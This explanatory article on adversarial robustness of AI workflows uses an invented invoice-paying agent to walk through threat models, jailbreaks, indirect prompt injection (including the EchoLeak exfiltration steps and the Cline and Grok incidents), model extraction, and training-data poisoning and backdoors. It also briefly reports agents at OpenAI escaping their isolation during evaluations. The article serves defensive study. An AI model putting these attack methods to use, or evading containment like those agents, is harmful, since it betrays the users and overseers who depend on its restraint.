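# Adversarial robustness of AI workflows: what it covers and how it is measured

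## What does it mean for an AI workflow to be adversarially robust?

An AI workflow, or pipeline, is a chain of models, data sources, tools and checks that carries out a task. It is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps doing what its owner intends, and leaks or damages nothing it should protect, while someone is trying to make it fail. Its degree of robustness is always relative to a particular attacker. For example, a workflow that withstands a stranger sending emails may fail immediately against an employee who can edit its database.

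Adversarial robustness belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It describes the defensive half of the work as designing systems that "can withstand these security and privacy challenges", and gives robustness as the common name for that quality. It excludes flaws that cause "failures outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", and leaves attacks on the underlying computing platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The second exclusion is a little awkward for a whole workflow, since an attacker can take the same money by fooling a model or using a stolen password.

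### An invented example: the accounts assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI workflow to handle invoices. A filter discards supplier emails that look like spam or fraud. This filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Software then looks up the supplier's record and past invoices in the company's database. A language model receives the email, the records and the company's standing instructions, and outputs the next step, which may be to file the email, reply to it or pay. A payment tool sends the money, but a person must first approve any payment above $10,000. The central part of the workflow is an agent, which is software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results back to it.

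| Stage | Text from outsiders | Harm that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Every incoming email and attachment | Fraudulent mail gets through, or genuine invoices disappear |
| Records lookup | Names, notes and old invoices that suppliers once wrote | False bank details, or another supplier's data, reach the model |
| Language model | The email and records, in one stream with the company's instructions | The model picks a wrong action or puts confidential terms in a reply |
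| Payment tool | Amounts and account numbers copied from the email | Money leaves the company |
| Human approver | A summary that the model wrote after reading the email | A large fraudulent payment gets a signature |

Outsiders' text enters the workflow openly through the inbox and less visibly through the records, which contain text from earlier emails. From there it passes through the whole chain. The harms that are hardest to undo happen where the workflow acts on the outside world, by sending a reply or making a payment.

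*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to read a company's fourth-quarter financial documents and email a summary to a colleague. The model processes the user's prompt and the documents' contents in the same way, so it cannot reliably tell a malicious instruction inside a document from a request by the user. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on language-model applications to the same cause, which is that data and instructions do not arrive in separate channels. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The accounts assistant likewise receives an invoice's payment instructions in the same stream of text as the company's rule about where money may go.

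### Attacks, accidents and a model's own aims

Accuracy describes the average case. Suppose the accounts assistant handles 9,999 of every 10,000 ordinary invoices correctly and pays the remaining one twice because of an odd date format. Its owner might well accept that. But a dishonest supplier who discovers the flaw will use that date format on every invoice, and the assistant will pay all of them twice.

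Robustness concerns this worst case, which is much harder to measure than the average case. One standard formulation, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), takes the damage done by the most harmful permitted change to each input and averages it over the inputs. A few hundred random samples usually give a fair estimate of an ordinary average, but the worst change for each input has to be searched for, and finding it exactly usually takes an impractical amount of computation. Random testing can miss rare failures completely, while an adversary may go directly to them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

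High accuracy can mislead a buyer. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that scores better on clean data does worse under strong attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report the same tendency in the research literature, where systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust and systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate.

Reliability is also distinct from adversarial robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, treats reliability as correct operation over time under the expected conditions of use. It defines robustness broadly, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A smudged scan or a misspelt supplier name tests robustness in this broad sense. Adversarial robustness concerns only problems that someone causes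 deliberately, but it sets a stricter standard. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that chance will not do so either. But years of processing invoices without trouble are little evidence that a workflow can withstand a determined fraudster.

Failures can also start inside the model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks through hostile or poisoned data, models with intentionally placed backdoors (hidden behaviour activated by a trigger), and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. Adversarial robustness covers the first two because both involve an attacker. A misaligned model can do the same damage without one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA,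 several US universities and elsewhere, cites a case in which, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, agents at OpenAI got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation that only sends hostile emails to a workflow would not look for such behaviour, though some of the barriers that contain attacks can also contain it.

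### What there is to protect

Adversarial robustness is a security property, so it has to specify what is being secured. The usual three goals are integrity, confidentiality and availability, as defined in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". An attacker breaks integrity by getting the accounts assistant to overwrite a supplier's bank details, confidentiality by getting it to reveal a competitor's prices, and availability by jamming it so that nobody gets paid.

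For attacks on AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues use a broader sense of integrity that also covers forcing a system to work against its intended objectives. In this sense, a payment to a fraudster violates integrity even if every record stays intact. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add a fourth attacker goal called misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use. The attacker in these cases is often the user, as in a jailbreak, where the user's input gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

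Telling a violation from normal work can be surprisingly hard, because the action itself may look the same in both cases. Sending $4,000 to a supplier is the accounts assistant's job. It is also what a successful theft looks like. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define agent security by context, through four properties:

- Task alignment: the agent pursues an objective that someone authorised, here the settling of genuine debts.
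- Action alignment: each single action serves that objective, so this payment matches a real invoice.
- Source authorization: the commands that the agent executes come from authenticated sources. A line in an email attachment does not qualify.
- Data isolation: information stays within the boundaries of privilege, so one supplier's terms never reach another.

The definitions add precision, and they also show how much information a check needs. Software that receives only an amount and an account number cannot determine whose instruction led to the payment. Siu and colleagues handle this with "oracle functions" that verify, as an agent runs, whether it has violated a property, but someone still has to build a good approximation of such an oracle for invoices.

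### The threat model

A workflow can be called robust only against a stated adversary, and the threat model describes that adversary. Carlini and colleagues require a threat model to set out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a workflow, it helps to split capabilities into access and resources.

The attacker's goal should be one that a real person could have. Carlini and colleagues remark that few people stand to profit from making self-driving cars misread road signs, though researchers often describe such attacks. Many people would have a motive to attack the accounts assistant. Goals also differ in which errors matter. Someone attacking a malware detector wants malicious programs to pass as harmless and rarely cares about making harmless programs look malicious.

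An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker sees the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Access covers what the attacker can change. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model and material the model will read, along with the ability to query the model. Resources are the attacker's tries, time, money and computing power. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and the constraints on what the attacker may alter.

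A usable threat model for the accounts assistant might assume an attacker who works at a registered supplier and wants money sent to their own account. They know how the workflow operates, including the filter's rules and the model's instructions, but have no passwords. They can write emails and attachments but have no direct access to the database, the model or the payment software. They can send up to 100 emails in a month and spend up to $5,000 on computing beforehand.

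Once the company writes down its threat model, a tester can prove its robustness claim wrong. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The company could dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, or a critic could refute the claim by bribing the approver. When there is a threat model, an attack that goes beyond its limits may still reveal something important about the system, but it does not refute the company's claim.

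Current research on agents often assumes an attacker with narrow powers. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker cannot alter the model's parameters or the software around it, and in each scenario controls one designated input channel or one existing component, such as the user's request, a web page or the agent's stored memory. This keeps the experiments clean but leaves open what happens when one attacker controls two channels. For example, a supplier might write today's email and also have written the notes now in the database.

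### Assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should keep messages safe even if the enemy has everything except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, saying that a defender should assume the adversary knows everything about how the defence works.

A workflow can still rely on some secrets, but they must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. The password to the accounts assistant's payment tool can meet both conditions. A secret list of phrases that the filter blocks probably fails the second, because a supplier can keep rewording emails and see which ones get a reply.

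Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the system is useful even if most real attackers know far less. Vassilev and colleagues agree that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and call black-box attacks the most practical. But a defence that survives a fully informed attacker also survives one who knows less, given the same goal and access. Surviving a poorly informed attacker doesn't show that the defence would survive an informed one, and attackers can learn about a system's design through leaks or from staff who change jobs.

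Even so, a list of failed attacks can't prove that a workflow is robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works, and a single successful attack is enough to disprove that.

### The whole chain

A workflow can withstand an attack that fools its model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines violations at the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which an agent reaches files, networks and other protected resources. A forbidden action that a check stops before execution does not count as a violation. The paper argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it. For example, a planted instruction might persuade the accounts assistant's model to pay a new bank account. If the payment tool accepts only accounts already on file, it rejects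 the payment, and the workflow has withstood the attack.

Such rules protect only against the attacks they describe. A rule that payments may go only to accounts on file stops an attacker from diverting a payment, but it does not stop a genuine supplier from inflating a bill. More generally, the paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people meant, and that checking this remains an open research problem.

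Human approval can also fail. A person may misunderstand a permission prompt, and the accounts assistant's approver reads a summary written by a model that has just read the attacker's text. Approval also protects only against actions that require it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly let a network utility called ping run without it. Instructions that a researcher hid in a code file could use ping to send out secret keys. Similarly, a thief could try to get the accounts assistant to make a payment of $9,999, which wouldn't need approval.

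### From spam filters to agents

People were attacking learned classifiers long before chatbots became a concern. Biggio and Roli date the first research papers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. A linear filter adds up weighted evidence from words, so spammers misspelt suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached image. Defenders began using software to read the text in images, and spammers defeated it by adding random noise, much as websites distort letters to keep out spam bots.

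In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those on training and those on the finished system, a division the field still uses. The subject drew wide attention only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks misidentify the objects in a picture. Hundreds of papers followed, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues complained that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect.

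Language models broadened the study of adversarial robustness, because anyone who can write can now attempt an attack and developers began connecting the models to private data and tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the pattern seen with image classifiers is repeating, as attackers still get past model-based defences without much extra effort. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents that make persistent changes outside their own systems, and excluded chatbots that only generate text.

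## How do attackers act on a workflow while it runs?

In a run-time attack, the attacker uses the inputs that the finished workflow already accepts, such as an email or a typed question, and the outputs it returns. The attack does not change the model or its training data.

### Evasion of classifiers and filters

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker is typically an outsider who controls only their own message. The attack breaks integrity because the filter no longer works as intended. Some of the best-known cases come from computer vision. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

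A linear filter, the kind spammers first learned to beat, shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the accounts assistant's filter turns each email into n numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight wᵢ, and rejects the email if the sum is too high. An attacker who can shift each number by at most ε lowers the sum most by subtracting ε from numbers with positive weights and adding ε to those with negative weights. This reduces the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 numbers, weights that average 0.01 in size and shifts of 0.05, the sum falls by 5. Each shift lowers the sum only slightly, but the reductions add up, so the effect grows with the number of inputs.

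Close to any one input, deep networks often behave almost linearly. A white-box attacker computes the slope at that point, uses it to change the input slightly, and repeats. A black-box attacker sends variants of the input and watches which ones get through. Text makes this more awkward because words can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers substitute whole words or rephrase. Software that screens emails for planted instructions is often a classifier too, and attackers can evade it in the same way.

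### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is misuse by the user, who controls the prompt and often the whole conversation. For example, a clerk might get the accounts assistant's model to write forged invoices by claiming they are for a fraud-awareness course.

Jailbreaks work because refusal is a tendency the model learned from training examples, with no separate program inside the model to enforce it. Training also made the model good at following instructions and playing roles, and a suitable prompt can make these tendencies conflict with refusal. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that spread soon after ChatGPT's release. Users invented a scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or had it simulate a "developer mode" with uncensored output. Other researchers got past filters by splitting a forbidden request into parts. None of these methods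 required access to the model's internals.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack built on one model often works on another. Attackers who can't see the internals of their target can therefore train or download a substitute, attack it with white-box access, and send the result to the real system.

Suppose a supplier builds a linear filter with weights wᵢ, and the company's linear filter has weights vᵢ. The supplier shifts each number by ε against the sign of wᵢ, so the company's sum falls by ε times the total of vᵢ·sign(wᵢ). That total is positive whenever the two filters mostly treat the same features as suspicious. Filters trained on similar emails probably will, since the same words indicate fraud in both sets. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found that a change computed to make one image classifier err also caused errors in classifiers trained on different pictures.

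Jailbreaks can also transfer between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute odd-looking strings that suppressed refusals. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's commercial models but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Attacks in plain English can transfer because developers train nearly all assistants to follow plain-English instructions.

### Indirect prompt injection

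In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker tries to turn a model against its user by planting instructions in content the model will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only control of an email, a web page or some other text that reaches it. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can plant instructions for anything the workflow is able to do.

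A language model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes what is likely to come next. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give it less authority, but the markers are also tokens, and the model learns to follow them only to some degree. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre objected in December 2025 that such methods try to separate instructions from data in "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

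For this reason the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be manipulated into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a supplier who can't send money could manipulate the accounts assistant into sending it.

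Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023. Until then, people had mostly assumed that whoever attacked a model would be the one typing. The paper argues that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text resembles running a stranger's code. It describes several ways to deliver the instructions:

- An attacker can leave them on a public page for a search engine to find.
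- They can email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox.
- They can trick a user into copying and pasting them.
- A short instruction can send the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

The team tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat, running in a browser sidebar, followed instructions that were on the open page but invisible to the user. An attacker could supply only a goal, and the model could work out how to start a conversation or what to search for. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

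### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Suppose a supplier sends the accounts assistant a genuine $4,000 invoice with a cover letter. One paragraph of the letter, written like a routine office notice, says the account on file is out of date, gives a new one, and asks that the notice be left out of any summary.

The filter passes the letter, which looks like hundreds of others. The lookup software then adds the supplier's record, with the old account number. The model now has a company rule to pay the account on file and a letter that gives a reason to make an exception. It might flag the conflict or output a payment to the new account. A supplier who had already planted the new number in the company's records could use a less persuasive letter.

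The payment tool executes the model's output as a command, and no person sees it first because the amount is below $10,000. Even if the invoice had been for $12,000, the approver would have received a summary that didn't mention the new account. If the model could only answer questions, the result would be a wrong sentence, which a clerk could check against the file.

Restricting payments to accounts on file would stop this theft, but the supplier could instead ask for a reply listing competitors' prices. That reply would breach confidentiality without using the payment tool.

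A tired clerk might fall for the same letter, but normally wouldn't see instructions written in white text on a white background. A letter that works on one company's AI assistant might also work on every other company using the same assistant.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to the model's prompt. It had several defences against this sort of attack, but researchers at Aim Security, a security vendor, got past all of them. The flaw they found, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), allowed an outsider to extract the retrieved material by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

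Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers evaded it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also needed Copilot to retrieve the email when an employee asked about something else. Many retrieval systems represent each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that such a system would split into many passages, and gave each passage a heading on a common office topic.

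They had also considered misspelling words to spread copies of the text more widely in the embedding space. In a test on an OpenAI embedding model, misspellings moved a text's embedding a long way, and a language model could probably still understand the text. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they had no suitable substitute to prepare the copies on.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the email's instructions directed it to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The browser would load the image automatically, sending that information to the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The browser also blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed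 to it. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot left it out of its references.

The attack was "zero-click" because the employee only had to use Copilot as usual. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both went public on 11 June. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" in its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, and reports that Microsoft knew of no case in which the flaw had been exploited against customers.

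The discoverers' statements conflict on whether administrators could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so. But the company's shorter question-and-answer page, Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That would presumably have blocked the attack.

EchoLeak was also less new than its publicity suggested. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The main difference was that the user had to click it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He traces all these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious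 text and a way to send data out.

A similar attack called ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025 and since fixed, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the agent had access to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the theft, because the stolen data left from the agent's own servers.

### Attacks in real use

By 2026 people were using prompt injection outside the laboratory, though the confirmed damage was small. One of the clearest losses involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had a cryptocurrency wallet controlled through its account on X. In May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an outside attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded reply to get Grok to authorise a transfer. The wallet lost about $150,000, of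 which its provider, Bankr, says 80 percent has been returned. The attacker addressed Grok directly rather than hiding instructions in a document.

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in a report's title could therefore make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared a storage cache with the process that published new releases. An attacker could reach the publishing credentials by planting files in that cache.

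A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. The company then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February someone used the exposed one to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security vendor, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline's post-mortem attributes the exposure to the injection flaw but does not trace how the credential was stolen.

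Security vendors have found other kinds of attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Both companies sell security products and have some interest in the threat looking large, but the emails closely resemble what the accounts assistant would face.

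For a sense of scale, the best source is an academic survey. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Many were defensive, and the categories overlap:

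| Purpose of the planted text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues also tried the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received plain text, and about 1 percent or less when the page's structure was preserved. An agent with tools and a long task might comply more or less often.

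Google's security teams reported similar findings in April 2026 from a scan of the public web. They found mostly pranks and attempts to influence search results, with few attempts at theft and little sophistication. But detections in the malicious category rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both scans probably undercount the most capable attackers. They searched for recognisable phrases, and the EchoLeak email succeeded by avoiding such phrases. They also could not cover private email, where an attacker can choose a victim who has something valuable to steal.

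The planted text can also come from a supplier of the workflow's own tools. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool had returned error messages with instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company used the messages to request the user's login name, the computer's public address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected abuse and promised to stop. The developer who discovered it sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. The valid security certificate on his connection confirmed where the message came from, but not whether an agent should obey it.

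Google's engineers don't expect a final fix for indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### Extracting secrets through queries

Some attackers only ask questions and record the answers. These attacks break confidentiality, and the easiest target is usually the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model receives these instructions in the same sequence as the question, so it can repeat them. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 data-theft injections, nine of which were requests for the system prompt. A thief might learn from the accounts assistant's system prompt that nobody checks payments below $10,000.

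Training data is harder to extract because the text is no longer in the model's context. But models memorise some passages, especially ones that appeared many times in training. An attacker can generate many outputs and keep the ones the model assigns unusually high probability. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with names and phone numbers.

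In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. One method computes

log p(record | target model) − log p(record | reference model),

where the reference model did not train on the record. The subtraction matters because any model finds some text predictable, such as "thank you for your order". A high score suggests that the target saw this particular record. If the training data came entirely from patients at one clinic, that is enough to reveal that someone was a patient there. The result is only a probability, and the signal tends to be weak when a very large model saw the record once.

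An attacker can also copy the model. If the accounts assistant's linear filter returned its exact score, and the attacker could choose its n input numbers directly, they could recover the filter completely with n + 1 queries. An input of all zeros gives any constant term, and changing one number at a time gives each weight. Returning only "accept" or "reject" makes this harder. An attacker can't recover a large language model this simply, but they can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. Even a rough copy may be good enough for building attacks that also work on the original.

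### Exhausting time and money

An attacker can also make a workflow too slow or expensive to use, which breaks availability. Anyone who supplies input can try this, because the amount of work depends partly on what they send. Agents are particularly exposed because they typically send the model everything they have read so far at each step. If an agent starts with L tokens and adds t at every step, the model receives kL + tk(k − 1)/2 tokens over k steps. An agent that handles a 200-page attachment of about 100,000 tokens in 20 steps therefore sends the model at least 2 million tokens. Software can reuse some of the computation, which reduces the expense but doesn't eliminate it.

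Google's scan found a website that tries to lure AI readers to a page of text that never finishes loading. Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected ask for endless output instead. A website owner may see such a trap as self-defence against unwanted crawlers, but it can also tie up an agent doing a legitimate task. A limit on pages and steps per email could protect the accounts assistant, but it would then need somewhere to send the occasional legitimate document that exceeds the limit, such as a 200-page contract.

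## How do attackers act through training data, memory and components?

An attacker can also corrupt something that the workflow will use later. Poisoning means corrupting training data, a knowledge base or stored memory so that a system misbehaves. Attackers can also tamper with a finished model or an agent's tools. When the corrupted part comes from an outside supplier, this is a supply-chain attack. The harm may come months after the attacker has finished, and the input that triggers it can look ordinary.

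| Corrupted part | Access the attacker needs | How long it lasts | Why ordinary tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A web page that developers collect, or a role in supplying examples | As long as the model, though later training may weaken it | Test inputs don't contain the trigger or the chosen target |
| Model weights | A published model that others download, or control of the training process | Until the owner replaces the model | The model does well on normal tasks |
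| Knowledge base | Permission to add or edit one document | Until someone removes the document | Only a few questions retrieve it |
| Agent memory | Any content that the agent reads and saves | Until someone deletes the entry | The harm happens in a later session |
| Tools | A new tool, or control of an existing one | As long as the tool stays connected | The tool works, and its code may be clean |

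### Poisoned training data

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. After training on it, the filters blocked genuine messages. If the accounts assistant's filter retrains every week on emails that staff mark as spam, an attacker could make it block real invoices by sending junk mail full of invoice vocabulary.

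Ordinary tests usually catch this because accuracy drops. For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measure the damage through perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the damage on clean text is

Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1.

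In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage Δ was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the amount of poison and a was not a whole number. Standard smooth theory predicts a = 2, because poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and near its minimum the error grows with the square of that shift. They suggest that the difference comes from rare training examples that carry a lot of information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of this information. In their mathematical model, the exponent then falls below 2, so small amounts of poison do more damage than the smooth theory predicts.

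Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs, such as emails from one fraudulent supplier. An attacker who controls the labels on training examples can add some with the wrong label. If someone else assigns the labels, the attacker has to alter the content of the examples, which is harder. Either way, overall accuracy hardly changes, and a test set of 10,000 emails may include none from that supplier.

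A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier then assigned pictures with the patch to the attacker's chosen category. Testers who don't know about the patch have no reason to include it, so their tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

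### Measuring a backdoor

Because a backdoor has to work when triggered and stay hidden otherwise, it takes several numbers to describe one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use three rates:

- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.
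- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally.

An attacker wants all three to be high. The attacker's effort is usually measured by the share of the data that is poisoned, which depends on what counts as the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed over 90 percent of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. That was 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples, but under 0.4 percent of all 24,500 training examples.

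### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that controlling 0.001 percent was enough to create a lasting backdoor that made models produce gibberish. If an attack requires a fixed percentage of the text, larger models seem safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need to plant more documents.

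Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

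Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after seeing the trigger. The team had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

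At every model size, 250 documents were enough to produce increases above 200 by the end of training, while 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. The share was over 20 times larger for the smallest model, but the attack was no stronger. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo the association.

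The planted behaviour was only gibberish output, which is a nuisance to users but far less harmful than an agent that steals money. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

They did find the same pattern in some smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

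### From a web page to a working backdoor

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, since anyone can write 250 of them. Getting content into some datasets is cheap because their publishers distribute a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change the content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a price of about $60 for poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. Developers can detect the change if the publisher also supplies a digital fingerprint of each original file.

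Public comment sections are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages from a large web crawl. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives

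0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting software could manage that, but the team simulated the comments rather than posting them, and real websites might block many. Adverts failed as a route because their text did not appear in the extracted pages.

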